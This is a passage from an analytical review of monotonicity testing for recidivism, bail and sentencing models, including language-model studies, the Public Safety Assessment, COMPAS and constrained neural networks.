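Much of the problem came from the data, in which the cancer returned in 45.1 percent of patients at the earliest stage in the trial but in only 28.4 percent at the next. Abbas and colleagues think the most likely reason is that doctors treated the more serious cases more aggressively. They argue that the data can't explain the model's errors on the number of tumours, because there the data matched medical expectations but the predicted risk still fell in 19.7 percent of edits. That argument is weaker than they suggest, because the test holds the other features fixed, and recurrence can fall with the number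 of tumours among otherwise similar patients even if it rises overall.

The usual checks did not detect the fault. Abbas and colleagues trained a second version that could not lower its risk estimate when any of the seven features got worse. Given one patient whose cancer returned and one whose cancer didn't, the two versions were almost equally good at ranking the first as higher risk, doing so about 72 percent of the time. The second version had no violations, but partly because it made almost no use of tumour stage, grade and carcinoma in situ, so its perfect score shows little about how it handles those three features. Abbas and colleagues write that the constraint "silences" them, which they consider safer than using them in the wrong direction.

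Violation rates also vary widely between models of the same general type. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) reports rates from 0.61 to 35.45 percent across ten models that combine many decision trees, each tested on 10,000 random points.

Holding everything else fixed is questionable when one fact normally changes others. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) examines a score used to prioritize patients for organ transplants. The score uses separate models for patients with and without cancer. In simulated patients, adding cancer sometimes raised predicted survival, which lowered the patient's priority. Among those aged 40 to 59, the violation rate was around 10 percent under one assumption about how cancer affects the other measurements and over 50 percent under others, though most of these violations were not statistically significant after correction. An extra conviction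 raises the same problem, since it may come with time in prison and a gap in employment.

### Applying the methods to a language model

A tester can use the felony specification on a language model with few changes if the prompt is a form with blanks, like the one in the bail experiment. The program edits the number, writes both prompts and compares the answers. Verification-based testing could work too, since a tree can be trained to imitate a language model's answers from the fields in the form. But a full case file has no fixed list of features to build a tree from, and a solver can't write a coherent account of a crime.

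Editing prose also makes the expected direction less certain. Christakis and colleagues tested a text classifier on hotel reviews by adding the complaints from one review to another. The rating became more positive in about 16 percent of pairs. Some of these may be false alarms, because a trivial complaint added to a furious review could reasonably make the guest seem less upset.

Direction tests also need more care when answers are random. For a computer game with an element of chance, Christakis and colleagues had the program play ten rounds from an easier starting position and ten from a harder one, and required at least as many wins from the easier one. Both sets used the same random numbers, so luck affected them equally. Without that control, the comparison is unreliable. Suppose a language model detains a defendant in half of its answers, whatever the record. If a tester asks ten times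 about the original defendant and ten times about a copy with a worse record, the copy will get fewer detentions about 41 percent of the time by chance.

The number of runs is another obstacle because, as Isychev and colleagues note, companies often charge for each use of a language model. Testing 12 properties on 5,000 pairs with ten seeds takes 1.2 million runs, while asking once about every defendant and edited version in the bail experiment takes about 17,000. Testers could reduce the number by skipping runs that can't reveal a violation. If the model releases a defendant, for example, they need to ask about the worse versions only if they also want to know how often the answer changes.

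## Later studies of how language models weigh offence facts

The later studies discussed here don't repeat the bail experiment on a newer model, so they don't show whether its 5 percent figure still holds. A newer model could contradict itself less often because it reasons better, or more often because it responds to details that GPT-3.5 ignored.

Later studies have measured how well language models predict real outcomes and sentences, and how much a single fact changes the average sentence. Neither measure can show whether an individual defendant would be treated more leniently if the facts of the case were worse. Comparing a case with an edited version of it can show this, but the one study here that edits the facts of the offence asks the model for a verdict, not a risk score or sentence.

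### Accuracy on reoffending and bail

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, asked three language models to predict reoffending for 1,000 of the Broward County defendants. The models were GPT-4o, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and the much smaller Mistral NeMo. The prompt gave nearly the same facts as the one in the bail experiment, but asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The researchers ran each model three times at temperature 0.

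They compared the answers with two existing sets of predictions. The first came from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who had asked 20 paid online workers the same question about each defendant, and the researchers used the majority vote. The second came from COMPAS, and the researchers counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

The three language models were no more accurate than the workers, and on average their accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's. In the data, 47.6 percent of the defendants reoffended. The workers and COMPAS both predicted about that share, while all three language models predicted more.

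The models agreed with the workers on 83 to 87 percent of defendants but with COMPAS on only 60 to 67 percent. The workers and COMPAS agreed with each other on 69 percent. This is probably because the models and the workers read the same short description, whereas COMPAS uses a longer questionnaire. The models' agreement with the workers suggests that they weigh a criminal record roughly as lay people do. It doesn't show that they weigh it in the right direction for every defendant, because nobody changed a defendant's record and asked the models again. Many of the 13 to 17 percent of cases in which the models and the workers disagreed could also be reversals.

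Mallari and colleagues changed other parts of the prompt. When they attached a photograph to the description, GPT-4o and Llama predicted reoffending less often. A placeholder image that showed no face had almost the same effect, so the researchers conclude that the mere presence of an image changed the answers. However, in the photo experiments they also told the models to act as a judge, because GPT-4o otherwise refused to answer most of the time. That instruction could explain some or all of the change. In another experiment, Llama predicted that far fewer defendants would reoffend when it was told to ignore race and other protected characteristics.

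If an irrelevant image or a line of instructions can change many predictions, the two versions of a case in an edited pair need identical prompts apart from the edited fact. Otherwise the tester can't tell which difference changed the answer.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared a language model with a working judge. Their data came from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release on a promise to return. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score calculated from nine factors, including age and prior convictions. The analysis covered 1,891 first-arrest cases, 25 percent of which led to new criminal activity. The researchers gave Llama 3 each person's risk-score inputs and asked it to choose between cash bail and release.

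Llama 3 never decided a real case, so its errors can be only partly observed. If the judge released someone for whom Llama 3 would have required bail, the records show whether that person stayed out of trouble, and so whether bail would have been unnecessary. If the judge required bail and Llama 3 would have released the person, nobody knows what would have happened without bail. The researchers therefore calculated the highest and lowest possible values of the difference in error rates, given what they could observe.

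Even with this uncertainty, they found that Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, overall and among men, women, white and non-white defendants. This harsher approach brought no clear gain in safety, since the two generally didn't differ significantly in how often they released people who went on to commit a new crime. The result comes from interim data and an older model, and they present it as an illustration of their method.

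A model's harshness is separate from whether it weighs facts in the right direction. A rule that requires bail from everyone passes every direction test, while a model that requires bail as often as the judge could still choose some of the wrong people because it mishandles an extra conviction. The researchers could easily have tested for this, since the inputs are a short list of facts and they set Llama 3 to give the same answer each time.

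### Accuracy and plausibility of sentences

Most work on sentencing uses Chinese court records, which are available in large numbers. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A man defrauded his victim of 50,000 yuan by falsely claiming to own timber. He confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness. In his province, amounts of 50,000 yuan or more count as "huge", which raises the sentencing range from at most three years in prison to between three and ten. The court sentenced him to three years.

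This case would suit a direction test. A tester could delete the repayment and check that the predicted sentence doesn't get shorter, or lower the amount to 49,000 yuan and check that it doesn't get longer. Chen and colleagues instead divide sentences into ten intervals, such as six to nine months, and measure whether the predicted sentence falls in the same interval as the real one. The largest model they tested without extra training, Qwen3-235B, chose the right interval for 38.05 percent of cases in one dataset and 37.28 percent in another. A much older method that mostly counts words reached 42.05 percent on the first dataset.

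Low accuracy is a good reason not to use these models for sentencing, but it doesn't show how often their predictions move in the wrong direction when a fact changes. Suppose a model predicts eight months for a thief who repaid the victim and seven months for an otherwise identical thief who did not. If the real sentence would be between six and nine months in both cases, this method counts both predictions as correct, although their order is wrong. A model that added two years to every correct sentence would get the order right but miss nearly every interval.

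Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, score how plausible a sentence is for the charge when training models to predict Chinese criminal judgments. For each charge, they fit a bell curve to the sentences in the training data, cut off at the shortest and longest sentences observed. A predicted sentence's score is the height of the curve at that sentence divided by the curve's greatest height. They call this "charge-to-sentence consistency", but it does not measure consistency between two versions of a case.

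Suppose that sentences for some charge average 12 months with a standard deviation of 6 months. If 12 months is within the observed range, the score for a sentence of s months is

exp(−(s − 12)² / 72).

The table compares two models on an offender with no record and on a copy with several prior convictions.

| | Sentence without priors | Score | Sentence with priors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
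| Model 1 | 14 months | 0.95 | 11 months | 0.99 |
| Model 2 | 12 months | 1.00 | 24 months | 0.14 |

Model 1 gives the offender with the longer record a shorter sentence, yet both of its scores are nearly perfect. Model 2 orders the sentences correctly but gets a very low score for the second one, because 24 months is unusual for the charge. The score can identify absurd sentences, such as ten years for a minor theft. But used alone as a training target, it would push every sentence toward the average for its charge, making the model less responsive to aggravating and mitigating facts. Kang and colleagues reduce this problem by also rewarding closeness to the sentence the court imposed.

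### What an average effect can hide

Regression comes closer to a monotonicity check because it estimates whether a fact raises or lowers the model's sentence, and by how much. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used it to study 16 language models. They took real Chinese judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. They produced 177,100 versions of case facts, covering 65 kinds of detail. They then estimated each detail's average effect on the logarithm of the prison term, comparing each version only with other versions of the same case.

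Hu and colleagues varied details that should make no legal difference, and left out cases in which a detail could matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a trial for taking bribes. Their study is therefore an invariance test, and it found widespread failures in all the models. The same method would work for a fact that should move the judgment in a known direction, such as the number of prior convictions. But the average result could look reassuring even if there were many violations.

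Suppose a tester takes 100 cases, adds one prior conviction to each and asks a model for both sentences:

| Number of cases | Change after adding a conviction |
|---|---|
| 80 | 3 months longer |
| 10 | No change |
| 10 | 4 months shorter |

The average effect is (80 × 3 − 10 × 4) / 100, or 2 additional months. The standard error is about 0.22 months, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 months. A researcher who reported only this coefficient could confidently conclude that the model gives longer sentences to defendants with more prior convictions. Yet one defendant in ten would get a shorter sentence for having a longer record. A larger sample would narrow the interval without changing that proportion.

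The reversals may also be concentrated in one group. If all ten were drug cases and the sample contained only 20 of those, half of the drug defendants would get a lower sentence with an extra conviction. A researcher could find this by estimating the effect for drug cases separately, but only if they thought to do so. Counting the pairs in which the sentence fell would reveal the problem immediately, without additional data.

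An average near zero is just as hard to interpret, because the model may be ignoring the fact, or the fact may raise some sentences and lower others by similar amounts. Hu and colleagues can distinguish the two because they also report how often the sentence changed at all, which they call inconsistency. They found that more inconsistent models tended to be less biased, meaning that their sentences moved less systematically in one direction. Changes that cancel out would produce this pattern.

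A regression on unedited cases is weaker still, because people with long records differ from first offenders in many other ways and may face different kinds of charges. If many people with long records are in court for petty theft, a model could give them shorter sentences on average than first offenders, even though adding a conviction to a case never shortens the sentence.

Asking a model to compare two people directly avoids averages but raises a similar problem. In one prompt from *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), the model must choose which of two people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC, is more likely to be arrested again within four years. One is a 48-year-old man with no prior arrests, and the other is a 60-year-old woman with a felony conviction. Neither answer would violate monotonicity, because the two also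 differ in age, sex and current charge.

If a tester instead gave the model two versions of one person, the model would probably pick the right one because only the extra conviction would differ. It might still rank them wrongly when assessing each separately, which is how a court would use it. The prompt also allows no tie, so a model that rated the two equally risky would have to choose arbitrarily.

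### Removing the grounds for a conviction

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, tested whether language models drop a guilty verdict when an edit removes the legal basis for it. They call the failure to do so "guilty bias". Each pair consists of a real Chinese case whose facts establish a given charge and an edited copy whose facts no longer do. The model reads one version at a time and decides whether the facts establish the charge.

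The edits are of three types. Some remove an element of the offence, for example by stating that a defendant accused of handling stolen goods did not know they were stolen. Some add a justification, either self-defence or necessity. Others add a reason the defendant isn't responsible, such as being too young or having a mental disorder that left them unable to control their conduct. A mental disorder can count for or against the defendant in a sentencing or bail decision, but its effect is clearer here because the question is only whether the defendant is guilty, not how dangerous they are.

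The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write the edited versions. They first had it remove phrases that gave away the court's conclusion, and they did not allow the new text to state that the defendant was innocent. Each edit also had to cover every act that could support the charge, since self-defence in one fight, for example, would not excuse a second assault. After automatic checks, 12,564 pairs remained. Two criminal-law students independently reviewed each pair, and a law professor settled their 1,492 disagreements. The final dataset has 11,478 pairs and covers 261 charges.

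Only 35.7 percent of the pairs remove an element of the offence. The researchers preferred to add a justification or a lack of responsibility wherever they could, since removing an element is easier and such pairs would otherwise have dominated the dataset. The overall failure rate therefore depends on this choice and doesn't estimate how often a model would fail on ordinary cases.

Wang and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They took the verdict to be whichever of two possible answers the model preferred, without letting it reason first. The table shows how many of the 1,150 test pairs got a guilty verdict for both versions. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper, and the group sizes are approximate.

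| Type of edit | Pairs | Qwen3-8B: both guilty | GLM-4-9B: both guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes an element of the offence | 410 | 123 (30%) | 180 (44%) |
| Adds self-defence or necessity | 205 | 181 (88%) | 124 (60%) |
| Adds a lack of responsibility | 535 | 313 (59%) | 214 (40%) |
| All | 1,150 | 617 (54%) | 518 (45%) |

These failures are common, but they don't violate monotonicity because the verdict stays the same, so they count as vacuous passes. Qwen3-8B ignored the defence in nearly nine-tenths of the self-defence pairs, and a tester who counted only movements in the wrong direction would have passed it on every one of those pairs.

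An extra prior conviction may reasonably leave a bail decision unchanged, so the test should require only that the decision not become more lenient. When a fact settles the question, the test can require the output to change. Including some edits that add decisive facts would also help interpret the other results. If a model still returns a guilty verdict when the prompt adds that the defendant acted in self-defence, its stable answers to smaller edits are poor evidence that it weighs facts sensibly.

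Some of the failures may come from how the question was worded rather than from a disregard for the facts. A model might take "the charge is established" to mean only that the defendant did what the charge describes, which is true even of a killing in self-defence. The edits that remove an element of the offence avoid this ambiguity, but the models still failed in 30 and 44 percent of those pairs. Larger models that can reason before answering may do much better, so these rates are not a guide to the systems a court might consider today.

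### Attempts to correct the guilty verdicts

The simplest correction would be to require a stronger preference for "guilty" before returning that verdict. This fixes some wrong convictions but also acquits people whose guilt the facts do establish. Wang and colleagues wanted a correction that responds to the difference between the two versions. Their method, also called PROSE, has three main steps:

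1. Take pairs that the model already judges correctly, and record how its internal activity differs between the guilty version and the edited one.
2. For each pair with two guilty verdicts, use those differences to find a small change in the model's internal activity that would reverse the verdict on the edited version. Reduce the part of the change that would also weaken correct guilty verdicts.
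3. Alter the model's weights so that it makes similar changes by itself, with a penalty for affecting its answers to other cases.

The researchers then returned to the test pairs for which the original model had given two guilty verdicts.

| | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited version now judged not guilty | 85.25% | 67.37% |
| Original version still judged guilty | 90.76% | 94.02% |
| Both verdicts correct | 76.34% | 62.16% |

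PROSE preserved more correct guilty verdicts than a stricter threshold that corrected the same share of wrong convictions. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-8B lost 8.5 percent of its correct guilty verdicts under PROSE and 17.5 percent under the threshold. For GLM-4-9B, the losses were 7.1 and 24.3 percent.

Subtracting the percentages also gives the number of outright reversals in this group, meaning pairs in which the corrected model acquits on the original facts and convicts on the edited ones. There were 2 among Qwen3-8B's 617 pairs and 4 among GLM-4-9B's 518. The correction made both models far more responsive while causing very few reversals. Its main drawback was that the models acquitted in both versions of 55 and 27 pairs, respectively.

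Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns the right verdicts from 9,181 training pairs, appeared to work much better. With it, Qwen3-8B gave two correct verdicts in 96.27 percent of the pairs that had originally failed. But Wang and colleagues also tested the models on a different kind of edit, rewriting the 1,150 original test cases at three levels of detail: only the accusation, part of the facts, and all of the facts. The table shows how often each version of Qwen3-8B found the charge established.

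| Model | Accusation only | Part of the facts | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Corrected with PROSE | 10.3% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

On average, the original model convicts slightly more often as the evidence increases, as it should, but it convicts almost everybody on an accusation alone. The fine-tuned model is worse, because it convicts in every case when it has no evidence and acquits in 1 percent of cases when it has all of it. Adding the incriminating facts must therefore have turned a conviction into an acquittal in at least 11 of the 1,150 cases.

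Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the model a shortcut specific to how they built the pairs. It may have learned to convict whenever it found no added excuse, since most of the training edits added a justification or a lack of responsibility. A bare accusation contains no excuse, so this rule would always produce a conviction.

PROSE depended less on such shortcuts but did not avoid the problem entirely. On cases from two other collections, the corrected Qwen3-8B still found the charge established in 46 and 50 percent of the versions with insufficient evidence. A model trained on edited pairs can therefore do very well on new pairs of the same kind without having learned to weigh evidence. Checking for this requires test pairs built differently from the training pairs.

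## What reoffending records and deployed risk scores show

Direction tests assume that adding a prior offence never makes the right answer more lenient. Reoffending records allow a partial check of this assumption because they show how often people with one, two or three prior offences reoffended.

### Juvenile charges in the Broward data

In *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, Chen and Zhang (2023) plotted the share of Broward County defendants who reoffended within two years against their number of juvenile charges. For felonies, the share rose substantially between no charges and one, then barely changed. For misdemeanors, it fell sharply between two charges and three. Among defendants with two juvenile charges, those with misdemeanors reoffended more often than those with felonies.

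Taken literally, the plot means that a program should lower its estimate of risk at the third juvenile misdemeanor. Chen and Zhang think the true risk keeps rising, but that the rise is hard to see because each further charge adds less risk than the one before and very few people have long juvenile records. An average over so few people can easily be off by more than the small amount that one more charge adds.

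They checked this explanation with simulated people whose outcome truly rises with the number of charges, x:

y = log(c + x) + noise.

A larger c makes the curve flatter. The noise has standard deviation σ. The number of charges follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so most people have none or one. Chen and Zhang generated 10,000 people, calculated the average outcome for each number of charges from 0 to 4, and checked whether the averages ever fell. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

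| What they varied | Values | Share of runs in which the averages fell somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness, c (σ = 0.2, λ = 0.5) | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 1.8%, 10.4%, 15.8%, 21.6% |
| Noise, σ (c = 10, λ = 0.5) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.7%, 8.3%, 20.1%, 24.9% |
| Average number of charges, λ (c = 10, σ = 0.2) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 29.8%, 20.1%, 7.9%, 3.4% |

Every row includes the setting c = 10, σ = 0.2, λ = 0.5. Its results are 10.4, 8.3 and 7.9 percent, so the figures are uncertain by a percentage point or two.

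Nearly all of these false drops occur between three charges and four, because only about 16 of the 10,000 people in that same setting have four charges. The true outcome rises by 0.074 at that step, but the average of 16 people has a standard error of 0.05. The average for four charges therefore has about an 8 percent chance of coming out below the average for three, which accounts for nearly the whole rate in the table. The earlier steps almost never produce a false drop because they involve many more people.

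False drops are probably more common in real records than in the simulation. Reoffending is a yes-or-no outcome, and when about half of a group reoffends, the standard deviation of that outcome is 0.5, larger than any σ in the simulation.

Comparisons between types of offence are even less reliable. Pairwise monotonicity requires that, starting from equal numbers of felonies and misdemeanors, an extra felony raises the risk at least as much as an extra misdemeanor. Chen and Zhang simulated two kinds of charge that met this requirement by construction, but the averages still violated it in 69.2 percent of runs. The higher rate for misdemeanors at two charges in Broward County is therefore very weak evidence that misdemeanors indicate a higher risk than felonies.

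The simulation shows that a rising curve could have produced the Broward plot, but a curve that levels off or falls slightly could have produced it too. Chen and Zhang also used the data file that Barenstein found to contain too many reoffenders. If the extra reoffenders were spread evenly across groups, they would raise every rate without changing the order, but a group as small as the one with three juvenile misdemeanors is unlikely to have an even share.

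### Rearrests of federal offenders

*The Past Predicts the Future* (Kyckelhahn and Cooper, 2017), a report for the US Sentencing Commission, followed 25,431 US citizens for eight years after they left federal prison or started probation in 2005. Federal sentencing guidelines give points for prior convictions, with more points for longer sentences, and sort offenders into six criminal history categories by their total.

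| Category | Points | People | Rearrested within eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–1 | 13,581 | 33.8% |
| II | 2–3 | 3,084 | 54.3% |
| III | 4–6 | 3,616 | 63.3% |
| IV | 7–9 | 1,996 | 74.7% |
| V | 10–12 | 1,121 | 77.8% |
| VI | 13 or more | 1,923 | 80.1% |

Among federal offenders released in 2005, the rearrest rate rises with each criminal history category. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Recidivism of Federal Offenders Released in 2010* (2021) found the same pattern for people released five years later, with rates rising from 30.2 percent in category I to 49.4 percent in category II and 76.2 percent in category VI.

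The rearrest rate rises less regularly when scores are compared point by point. It increases from 30.2 percent with no points to 46.9 percent with one and 56.0 percent with two, but falls to 52.7 percent with three. If people with two and three points had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap of that size about 7 percent of the time. The rate also falls from 77.3 percent at 10 points to 76.4 percent at 12, a difference far too small to establish with groups of about 400 people.

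The dip at three points may also have a real cause, because more points do not always mean more convictions. One prison sentence of over 13 months adds three points, while two minor convictions add two. Kyckelhahn and Cooper found that a more serious conviction isn't always associated with a higher rearrest rate. The rate was 53.4 percent for people with only one-point convictions, 71.3 percent for people with a two-point conviction, and 70.5 percent for people with a three-point conviction, although three-point convictions are generally for more serious crimes.

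These figures count arrests, including arrests for alleged breaches of probation or supervised release. Some people with long records may be arrested more often partly because the authorities watch them more closely.

### From groups to one person's file

The federal figures support the claim that people with longer records are, as a group, more likely to be arrested again. A direction test on a risk score depends on the claim that adding a prior offence to one person's file should raise the predicted risk, or at least not lower it. A direction test on a bail decision depends on the claim that a court should count the added offence against release, or at least never in favor of it. The first claim doesn't imply either of the others.

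Age is one reason. Among federal offenders released in 2010, the U.S. Sentencing Commission reports a rearrest rate of 72.5 percent for people under 21 and 15.9 percent for people of 60 and over. That is a wider range than the one between the lowest and highest criminal history categories. If people with two priors tend to be younger than people with one, they may reoffend more often only because of their age. Here is an invented example:

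| | One prior | Two priors |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate, under 30 | 60% | 57% |
| Reoffending rate, 30 and over | 30% | 27% |
| Share of the group under 30 | 50% | 80% |
| Reoffending rate, everyone | 45% | 51% |

People with two priors reoffend at a higher rate overall than people with one, but at either age they are less likely to reoffend. An edited pair keeps age fixed, so the copy with the extra prior should get the lower score, and the test would penalize a program that scored it that way.

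Age can also hide a real increase in risk. Kyckelhahn and Cooper point out that a person's record can only stay the same or grow over time, so older people tend to have longer records. Chen and Zhang argue that if risk rises with a feature while everything else stays the same, the average rate must rise too. That is true only if the other features don't change with that feature, and age tends to rise with the length of a person's record.

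Age appears to have only a modest effect on the comparison between categories in the federal data. The median age at release was 37 in category I, 34 in categories III and IV, and 39 in category VI. The rearrest rate falls by 10 to 12 percentage points per decade of age through most of adulthood, so the three-year difference between categories I and III would account for about 3 of the nearly 30 points between their rearrest rates. The higher age in category VI probably lowers its rearrest rate, which makes a long record look less predictive than it is.

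Another reason is that we can measure reoffending only among people who are free. Suppose judges release everyone with two priors, and half of them reoffend. Among people with six priors, 70 percent would reoffend if released, but judges release only the third with the best prospects, such as those with steady jobs, and 40 percent of these reoffend. The records then show a lower reoffending rate for people with six priors than for people with two, 40 percent against 50, although the rate would be 70 percent if everyone with six priors were released. A program trained on these records without employment data would rate people with more priors as lower risk. Selective treatment may have distorted the bladder cancer data in a similar way.

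This problem is smaller in the federal data, because most of the people in it had finished their prison sentences. But the data still leave out those serving the longest terms, and prisoners with long sentences are older when they are released.

Even a correct increase in predicted risk doesn't settle whether a court should release someone. A further conviction for shoplifting may raise the chance of another arrest for shoplifting without affecting the risk of flight or violence. A court that may detain people only on those two grounds then has no reason to change its decision. A court might also refuse to count an extra offence in someone's favour, even if it did go with a lower risk. Chen and Zhang argue similarly that if the penalty for a misdemeanor were greater than for a felony, someone might commit the felony instead. They also think a model should give recent mistakes more weight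 than old ones, even where the data suggest the opposite, because people deserve a chance to improve.

The argument about incentives works better for penalties than for risk scores, since few people choose their crimes by how a program will later count them. Forcing a risk score to follow an order that the data contradict will also give some people a score higher than their actual risk. The case for forcing the order is strongest where the data are too sparse to contradict it, as with the third juvenile misdemeanor.

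### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment, the score in the Dane County trial, can be checked without running it, because its formula is public. It rates the risk of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, from a US association of defense lawyers, sets out the points:

| Fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
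|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if under 21 |
| Another charge pending at the time | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
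| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | – |
| Older missed court date | 1 | – | – |

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) counts a previous sentence of incarceration toward a defendant's risk of a new arrest, according to Advancing Pretrial's *How the PSA Works*. It converts the totals for a missed court date and a new arrest into scores from 1 to 6, and uses the total for violence to determine whether the defendant gets a warning flag, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

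Each total is a sum of terms,

S = p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + … ,

where pⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points for the fact xⱼ. No entry for the criminal record subtracts points, and none gives fewer points for a higher count. If a tester adds a prior conviction and changes nothing else, every term stays the same or rises, so the total cannot fall. The conversion to a score from 1 to 6 keeps the order. The assessment is therefore monotone in priors for every possible defendant, which no amount of testing could establish for a language model.

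The risk score also stops rising early. For a 30-year-old with one felony conviction and one misdemeanor conviction, both nonviolent, ten more of each would leave all three totals unchanged unless they led to his first sentence of incarceration. The first and third violent convictions add points, as do the first and second recent missed court dates. The federal rearrest rates partly support such caps because the largest increase comes with the first criminal history point, but the rates keep rising long after it. They cover convicted offenders over eight years, so they can't show where a score for defendants awaiting trial should stop rising.

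Many of the edits in the bail experiment would not change a Public Safety Assessment score. The score depends on whether the current charge is violent but not on whether it is a felony. The Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) specifies that only the adult record counts, so a test that added juvenile charges would always pass, but only because the score ignores them. The assessment also satisfies pairwise monotonicity only by a tie, since a first felony conviction and a first misdemeanor conviction each add one point.

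The guarantee holds only if nothing else in the file improves at the same time. Suppose police arrest a man with no convictions while he is waiting for trial on a misdemeanor theft charge. The pending charge adds 3 points to his risk score for a new arrest. If a court had already convicted him of the theft, he would have 1 point for the conviction and none for a pending charge, so his total would be 2 points lower, unless the conviction came with a jail term. This may be sensible, since a new arrest during an open case could be a worse sign than an old conviction. But a tester who replaced "charged" with "convicted" and expected a higher score would wrongly report a violation.

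Judges also weigh the score along with other information, as Advancing Pretrial's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) notes. The formula guarantees nothing about their decisions.

### Reconstructing COMPAS

COMPAS is harder to check because the company that sells it, Northpointe (now called equivant), keeps the full formula secret. Its guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as

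− w₁ · age − w₂ · age at first arrest + w₃ · history of violence + w₄ · vocation and education + w₅ · history of noncompliance,

without giving the weights. "History of violence" and the other later terms are themselves scores calculated from a questionnaire. If the guide is right, only the two ages can lower the result.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out more of the formula from the Broward County scores:

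1. They plotted the raw scores, from which COMPAS derives its 1-to-10 scale, against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that these scores mostly belonged to people with no earlier record and nothing else to raise their risk, so that only age determined them.
2. They fitted a curve to these lowest scores. A formula like the one in the guide would give a straight line, but the curve was steep for young people and flatter for older ones.
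3. They subtracted the effect of age from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history.

Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remainder of the COMPAS scores, so COMPAS seemed to depend only weakly on it for both violent and general reoffending.

Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction of COMPAS cannot test whether the score is monotone, because it assumes that no item in the criminal record ever lowers the score. They needed this assumption to interpret the lowest scores as the effect of age.

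They also found people with long records and very low scores for violence. Three examples:

| Violence score (1–10) | Arrests | Charges | Selected charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 28 | 11 of robbery with a deadly weapon |
| 1 | 22 | 40 | 3 of resisting an officer with violence, 1 of robbery with a deadly weapon |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | First-degree murder, aggravated battery with a deadly weapon |

None of these is a monotonicity violation, because nobody compared each score with the same person's score on a shorter record, but they are hard to reconcile with the published formula. In a 2018 preprint of the paper, Rudin and colleagues wrote that such scores "should be impossible" unless someone had entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. They mention a California case in which a mistyped criminal history led to the release of a defendant who then killed a bystander. A monotone formula does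 not prevent such mistakes, because it scores the record as entered, even if the record is wrong.

If each answer had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about three-quarters of 137-question questionnaires would contain at least one error. Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they suggest that a 1 percent error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire with more than 100 questions. The score for violence uses at most 26 of the questions, so only about 23 percent of people would have an error that could affect it, and one wrong answer would rarely hide 40 charges. Data errors may still explain the strangest scores, particularly if a clerk missed a whole record. But caps like those in the Public Safety Assessment could also explain some of them, since nearly all the questionnaire items are, according to the preprint, yes-or-no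 answers or counts with at most six values.

Replying for Northpointe, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza called the formula in the guide "a clearly informal description" that leaves out how COMPAS transforms its variables (quoted in Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*). They also objected that the reconstruction had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. Rudin and colleagues repeated part of their analysis of the general score with arrests and found a somewhat clearer link to criminal history. They now thought cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history, which makes their earlier conclusion of a weak link less secure.

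The reply also weakens the only public evidence that COMPAS is monotone. If the guide leaves out how the company transforms age, it may also leave out how the company transforms criminal history, in which case the score could fall as criminal history increases, despite the plus signs in the formula. Jackson and Mendoza state that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring process. If so, a sheriff's office could add an arrest to a defendant's file, recalculate the score and see whether it falls.

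## Building monotonicity into recidivism and credit models

The Public Safety Assessment's formula guarantees that an extra conviction never lowers the score. A model trained on past cases has no such guarantee, because it can learn false drops in risk that appear when very few people have long records. Developers can prevent this by limiting what the model can learn, or by training it without limits and then checking the result. Either way, they choose which features to constrain, so they can constrain the number of prior convictions and leave age unconstrained.

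### Models that can only rise

A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function called an activation. If no weight is negative and the activation never falls as its input rises, raising an input to the network cannot lower the final score. This holds for every possible input, and anyone can confirm it by checking the signs of the weights.

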